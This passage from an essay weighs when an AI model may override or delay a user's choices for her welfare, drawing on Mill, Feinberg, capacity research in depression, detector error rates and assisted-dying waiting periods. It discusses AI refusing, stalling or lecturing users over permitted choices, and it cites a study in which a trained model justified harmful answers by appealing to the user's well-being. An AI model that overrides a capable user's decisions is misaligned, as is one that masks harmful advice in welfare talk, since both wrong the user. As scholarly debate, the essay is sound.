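Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first would score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. The second would use a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third would come from following users over time and favouring whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

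Critics object that well-being is much harder to measure than approval. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, while advice may take months to affect well-being, which also has many other causes. If a new version of a model raised users' life satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, a simple trial would need about 157,000 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A large company has enough users to compare two versions, but it could not test every answer that way. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already affect long-term outcomes by training on engagement, without checking what the effects are. They want follow-ups to be voluntary, minimal and private.

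Later reports would share some of the faults of immediate ones. A depressed user may rate her life poorly however good the advice was, and people the chatbot has harmed may not answer the survey. A model trained to reduce regret could also learn to talk people out of regretting things, much as Alice's assistant soothed her worries.

A company that trains a model for well-being also has to decide what counts as well-being, and it is easier to impose a view than to discover the right one. A user who disagrees may find the model lecturing her. Anderson and colleagues would let her choose whether the model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, require it to explain any disagreement, and allow her to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer her. Sharma and colleagues are warier of building in a view of the good life, and argue that people have to discover their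 own values. The experiment by Williams and colleagues also suggests caution, because when the trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. That reasoning may not reflect what caused the answers, but it shows that a model can easily give bad advice while citing the user's well-being.

Models trained largely on short-term feedback may still give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people experienced in advising others to compare answers to Reddit posts about self-discipline. The participants ranked answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they considered likely long-term benefit. However, they were only predicting that benefit, and the researchers had excluded posts from people in crisis.

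In a separate survey of 148 students, many preferred a friend-like or ordinary chatbot to a coach for discussing a personal problem, so an optional coaching mode may miss some of the people it would help most. Choosing the mode is better evidence of what a user wants in the long run than a thumbs-up given in the middle of a bad night. But users can overrule the coach or switch it off whenever they like, so Ana could turn it on every Monday and off every Friday at six.

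## What should an AI do when it cannot tell whether a choice reflects welfare?

Suppose Ana leaves the coach switched on one Friday, and at six she asks it to cancel dinner. The coach has a record of her saying yes on Monday, but nothing to show whether she is exhausted, depressed or avoiding an argument with her partner. Its designers have to decide how likely cancelling is to be bad for her, and whether the coach should cancel anyway because how she spends her evening is her choice.

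### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce her if she is an adult in possession of her faculties. Part of the argument, like the economists' case for deference, is that she usually knows her own situation best. But Mill also writes that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", which seems to apply even when she is mistaken. (Mill was a utilitarian, so he may have defended this sovereignty only because he thought lives go better under it.)

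In Mill's best-known example, a man steps onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. An official may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg develops this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to stop a person from harming herself only if her choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as they need to find out whether it is. Ignorance, threats and mental illness can make a choice less voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows others to override a fully voluntary choice for her own good. Feinberg accepts only the soft kind, and doubts that it is paternalism, since it protects her from something she has not truly chosen.

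Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people are so predictably bad at pursuing their own goals that the state should sometimes take harmful options away from them. That may be a good argument for banning cigarettes, where the harm is well established, but it is a poor one for letting an AI overrule Ana about dinner when nobody knows whether the dinner would do her good.

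Under soft paternalism, the AI doesn't have to know what is good for a person, but it still has to judge how voluntary their choice is. Few choices are perfectly voluntary, so Feinberg requires a risky or irreversible act to be more voluntary than a trivial one before other people must refrain from interfering.

### Capacity in depression

Doctors usually decide whether a patient's choice has authority by assessing her decision-making capacity. In *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) reviewed how depression affects the four abilities involved. The ethicists in the review worry most about appreciation, the ability to see how information applies to one's own situation. A depressed woman may understand that a treatment helps most patients and still be certain that it could not help her. Jodi Halpern, one of these ethicists, describes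 patients so sure of a bleak future that evidence no longer affects their view of it. Another, Carl Elliott, raises a different problem, that a patient may appreciate a risk but not care what happens to her. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that low self-esteem is common and does not automatically remove capacity.

Estimates of how many depressed patients lack capacity vary a great deal. All of these come from psychiatric hospitals.

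| Patients | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 67 with depression | Clinical judgement after a structured interview | 31% lacked capacity |
| 96 referred for electroconvulsive therapy, most with major depression | Doctor's judgement | 21.9% lacked capacity |
| 92 with major depression | Test scores | 23.9% had at least one impaired ability |
| 35 with moderate or severe depression | Doctor's judgement, with no set method | 2.9% lacked capacity |

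In every study, most patients kept their capacity. The low figure in the last row may be due more to the method than to the patients' actual capacity, because test scores suggested that up to 20 percent of the same 35 people had some impairment. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* notes that clinicians have commonly classed depressed patients as incompetent only if they were psychotic. That convention may miss some people who can't appreciate their situation.

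The tests also have faults. The most widely used interview grew partly out of American court cases about antipsychotic drugs, and it probably detects delusions better than hopelessness. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, the interview takes 20 to 25 minutes and measures the four abilities mainly as intellectual skills.

An assessor can learn more from the severity of a depression than from the diagnosis. Hindmarch and colleagues report a strong link between severely depressed mood and lack of capacity. In *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023) studied 60 depressed people and concluded that capacity was altered in the 33 who had attempted suicide. The loss is often temporary. After a month in hospital, depressed patients who had lacked capacity had about five times the odds of regaining it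 as patients with schizophrenia and related disorders.

Both psychiatric and general medical patients can lack capacity. Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, describe an analysis of 58 studies in which 45 percent of patients in psychiatric settings and 34 percent in general medical settings could not consent to treatment or admission. The difference was not statistically significant. The meta-review left out studies of depression alone, so it offers little evidence about Ana's case, but it counts against treating a psychiatric label as proof of incapacity.

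Most people who talk to a chatbot are not in hospital, so an AI should presume that a depressed user has capacity unless there are specific signs that she lacks it. Those signs are easy to miss. The psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth observed that a depressed patient's refusal tends to strike doctors as "Just the way I would think if it happened to me". An AI that only checks whether her reasons sound sensible will miss the signs too.

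### Do graver decisions need more capacity?

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for capacity should rise with the danger of the choice. A patient might then have the capacity to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it. Mark Wicclair and other critics object that accepting and refusing the operation require her to understand the same facts, and that raising the standard whenever she disagrees with her doctor could let the doctor overrule her while claiming to respect her autonomy.

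One compromise keeps the standard of ability the same but demands more certainty that she meets it. Let c be the probability that she has capacity, A the wrong of overriding her if she does, and B the harm of deferring to her if she doesn't. Deferring is then better when

c × A > (1 − c) × B, or c > B / (A + B).

Suppose overriding a patient's refusal when she has capacity would do 10 units of harm. If she refuses a painkiller for a mild headache, deferring to her when she lacks capacity might do 1 unit of harm, so a doctor should defer if the chance that she has capacity is above 9 percent. If she will die without treatment, deferring when she lacks capacity might do 90 units of harm, so the doctor would need to be more than 90 percent sure that she has it.

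But A may rise with the stakes too. Forcing surgery on a capable woman wrongs her far more than making her take a pill. If A is also 90, the threshold falls to 50 percent. On Groll's account, it is also a mistake to think that a large enough benefit could outweigh A. The formula is only meant to help someone who doesn't know whether the woman's decision has that authority. It supports more careful checks before a grave decision, but not a presumption that anyone who makes one is incapable.

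### How often a flag is wrong

Designers might want an AI to be more cautious with users who seem depressed. A hypothetical detector flags 80 percent of depressed users and 10 percent of the rest, on a service where 5 percent of users are depressed.

| Out of 1,000 users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not depressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

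Only 40 of the 135 people the first test flags, or about 30 percent, are depressed. Among those also flagged by a second test of the same accuracy, 77 percent would be depressed, but only if the two tests made independent mistakes. Two tests that both react to gloomy language would mostly flag the same gloomy but healthy people.

A person can also be depressed without lacking capacity. Even if 31 percent of the depressed users lacked it, as in the highest hospital estimate, that would be about 12 of the 135 flagged users. If all the healthy users have capacity, an AI that stopped deferring to everyone it flagged would wrong roughly ten people with capacity for each one without it.

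The flag can still be useful if the response to it is mild. There are 95 false alarms for every 40 correct ones, so a response that harms each healthy person by 1 unit must help each depressed person by more than about 2.4 units to do more good than harm. A friendly question probably meets that standard, but locking 135 people out of a service to protect 40 probably doesn't, particularly since some of the 40 would be better off with access.

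### Who pays for a delay

When a request is irreversible, an AI or a doctor can wait to see whether the person still wants the same thing. Let p be the probability that her wish will last, and assume that waiting reveals whether it does. L is the loss from acting at once on a wish that would have passed, and C is the cost of waiting to someone whose wish lasts. Waiting is better than acting when

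(1 − p) × L > p × C.

Let p be the probability that a person's choice reflects her welfare. If p is 0.5, waiting is better than acting on the choice whenever a mistaken act would be worse for her than the delay. If p is 0.9, waiting is better only when the mistake would be more than nine times as bad as the delay. It almost certainly would be if acting too soon would take decades off her life, but it may not be if she has two weeks left and would spend them in severe pain.

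With p at 0.9, the delay saves 10 people in every 100 from a mistake but harms the other 90. Some of them may suffer for longer, lose capacity or die before the wait is over, and C has to include these harms. They might accept the rule as fair insurance against a mistake that anybody could make. But someone who has wanted the same thing for years can reasonably object that her own p is much higher than average.

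Some wishes that would eventually pass will also outlast the wait. Suppose half of the passing wishes disappear in the first week, half of the remainder in the second, and so on, and let L be 100 times the harm of waiting one week. With p at 0.9, the third week of waiting prevents enough mistakes to be worthwhile, but the fourth doesn't. With p at 0.5, waiting is worthwhile for six weeks. If the wish comes from a long depression, waiting helps only if someone uses the time to offer treatment.

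Most irreversible requests to an AI don't put a life at risk. If Ana asks it late at night to delete her friends' numbers, it can remove them from her phone and keep a copy for a month, which protects her from a mistake without making her wait. In an acute suicidal crisis, the argument for delay is overwhelming, because death can't be undone and the wish to die usually weakens. The AI should use that time to help the person reach others who can keep them safe.

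### Waiting periods in law

Assisted-dying laws strike this balance in very different ways.

| Law | If the person is not close to death | If the person is close to death |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, since 2022 | 12 weeks after the first medical consultation | 2 weeks |
| Canada, since 2021 | 90 days after the first assessment begins | No fixed wait |
| Belgium, since 2002 | 1 month after the written request | No fixed wait |
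| Spain, since 2021 | 15 days between two requests | 15 days between two requests |
| California, since 2022 | Not eligible | 48 hours between two spoken requests |
| Netherlands, since 2002 | No fixed wait | No fixed wait |

Canada and Spain allow a shorter wait if the person is about to lose capacity. Oregon's original law required a 15-day wait between spoken requests, and since 2020 doctors have been able to waive it for patients who are likely to die before it ends.

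Austria, Canada and Belgium all require less of people who are dying, as the formula suggests they should. A person with little time left has less life to lose by a mistake, and might not live through a month's delay. Supporters of California's 48-hour rule argued that patients were dying or becoming too ill during the earlier 15-day wait. Opponents can answer that two days is too short to tell a settled wish from a passing one.

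The waiting period a law requires may also differ greatly from how long people actually wait. The young Dutch psychiatric patients who died with medical assistance had typically waited more than three years.

For people with mental disorders, a waiting period is only one safeguard. Tripi, Giantesani and colleagues (2026) list others in *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, including repeated capacity assessments, independent psychiatric opinions, a full history of past treatment and an official review after the death. They also stress that failed treatments make recovery less likely but don't rule it out. Psychiatrists disagree about whether these safeguards can ever be enough. One article in the review argues that nobody can assess a psychiatric patient's competence to make this decision, but in a survey of 2,048 German psychiatrists, 72 percent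 thought assisted suicide could be legitimate in selected cases.

These procedures depend on trained people who meet the patient several times, read her records and are accountable for their decisions. An AI that talks to her for an hour cannot replace them, whichever side of the debate is right.

### What should the AI aim at?

Designers also disagree about what an assistant is for. The most common view is that it should find out what the user prefers and help her get it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Aiming to satisfy preferences spares designers from deciding how Ana should live, and it works well when she wants a train ticket.

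Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts her career before her relationships may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Designers can remove the effects of pressure or addiction only by using standards from outside her preferences, which is also true of economists' purified preferences. An assistant's information may also be out of date. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), developers usually collect preference data once, and the model keeps using it while its users change.

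A second view is that the AI should aim at the user's well-being. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, who offers judgement as well as carrying out instructions but leaves the final decision to the client. They distinguish guidance a user has authorised from goals somebody else has set for her. They also ask when an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, but leave the question open.

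Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a third aim, which is to meet the standards that suit the AI's role. They argue that this is what training on human ratings already does. A rater who marks an answer as more helpful is judging it as an answer, not reporting what would make her own life better. For a general assistant, the standard would be that of a good assistant, who

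- doesn't assume that she knows what the person wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another;
- admits that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best one;
- respects the values behind a request, and lets them change without manipulating them; and
- takes other people's interests into account.

This seems the most practical of the three for an AI that can't tell what is good for Ana. A good human assistant wouldn't need a theory of her welfare to say "You were looking forward to this on Monday. Shall I still cancel?" and then do as she asked. But such a standard still requires some judgements about welfare. A crisis counsellor should respond to despair differently from a secretary, and a general chatbot may have to act as both in the same conversation, so someone has to decide when it should switch roles.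 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that society should settle such standards collectively.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares the objection to serving preferences, but replies that agreement is not enough either, because people who negotiate a standard may build their own harmful values into it. It calls for a minimum that no negotiation can lower. The danger is real for people choosing under pressure. If everyone around a sick woman agrees that the old should not burden the young, an AI following a standard they negotiated might sympathise with her wish to stop being a burden, when it ought to ask who gave her the idea. A fixed minimum could rule this out, though somebody would still have to choose it.

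A standard for an assistant's role has to cover months of use as well as single answers, because an assistant could behave well in every conversation and still leave Ana less able to decide without it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, including evidence that using AI changes people's self-confidence.

### Asking, informing, waiting, involving others and refusing

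An AI that cannot tell whether a choice reflects the chooser's welfare has only a few ways to respond, whatever its aim. These differ in how much information about her welfare they require.

| Response | What the AI has to get right | If it is wrong about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A question is worth the interruption | She answers a needless question |
| Inform | Which facts she lacks, and which of them matter | She gets a lecture or a slanted picture |
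| Wait | A mistake would be much worse than a delay | She bears the delay for nothing |
| Involve others | She needs help, and these people will give it | She loses her privacy, or worse |
| Refuse | Helping would do her more harm than good | She goes without, or looks for help elsewhere |

Asking relies least on the AI's own view of what is good for her. Sharma and colleagues count it as protective when a chatbot asks questions such as "What matters most to you here?" or reminds the user that the decision is theirs. However, "Are you sure you want to let your friends down?" is a judgement phrased as a question, and even a neutral question would soon become pressure if the AI asked it every Friday.

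Informing requires more judgement, because the AI has to choose what to mention. It is most useful when Ana's choice depends on a belief she can check. If she thinks her friends invited her out of pity, the AI can remind her that one of them changed the date so she could come. *SIGMA* (2026) includes principles under which a model should point out risks the user may have overlooked and then respect the user's choice. One of its reasons is that the user, not the model, has to live with the consequences. That is a good reason to let the user decide, but it doesn't show that the user will decide well. Hearing about a risk again also won't help much if the user can't appreciate it.

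An AI can also escalate its response gradually. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for patterns over several conversations, such as growing distress, lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The AI would first slow down and point out the pattern, then challenge the user, and suggest outside help only if the stakes were high. Each step gives the user a chance to correct the AI before it does anything drastic. In an acute crisis there may be no time for the early steps.

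Refusing usually relies most on the AI's judgement of what is good for her, but the AI may instead decline to decide for her because it is the wrong adviser, which is a judgement about its own role. Refusing to help is also less intrusive than stopping her. Bob, the patient who refused a feeding tube, could demand that his doctor leave him alone, but that right doesn't oblige anybody to assist him. The difference between refusing and stopping her shrinks if she depends on the AI. For example, a disabled woman who can only send messages through her assistant can't cancel dinner if it won't write the message.

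Involving another person can be the safest response or the most dangerous, depending on whom the AI chooses. Someone who knows Ana can help judge her situation, so the AI needs less confidence in its own assessment. But if it reacts to her despair by contacting the partner she lives with, it may alert the person she is afraid of. It would do better to ask her in advance, when she is calm, whom she would want it to call.
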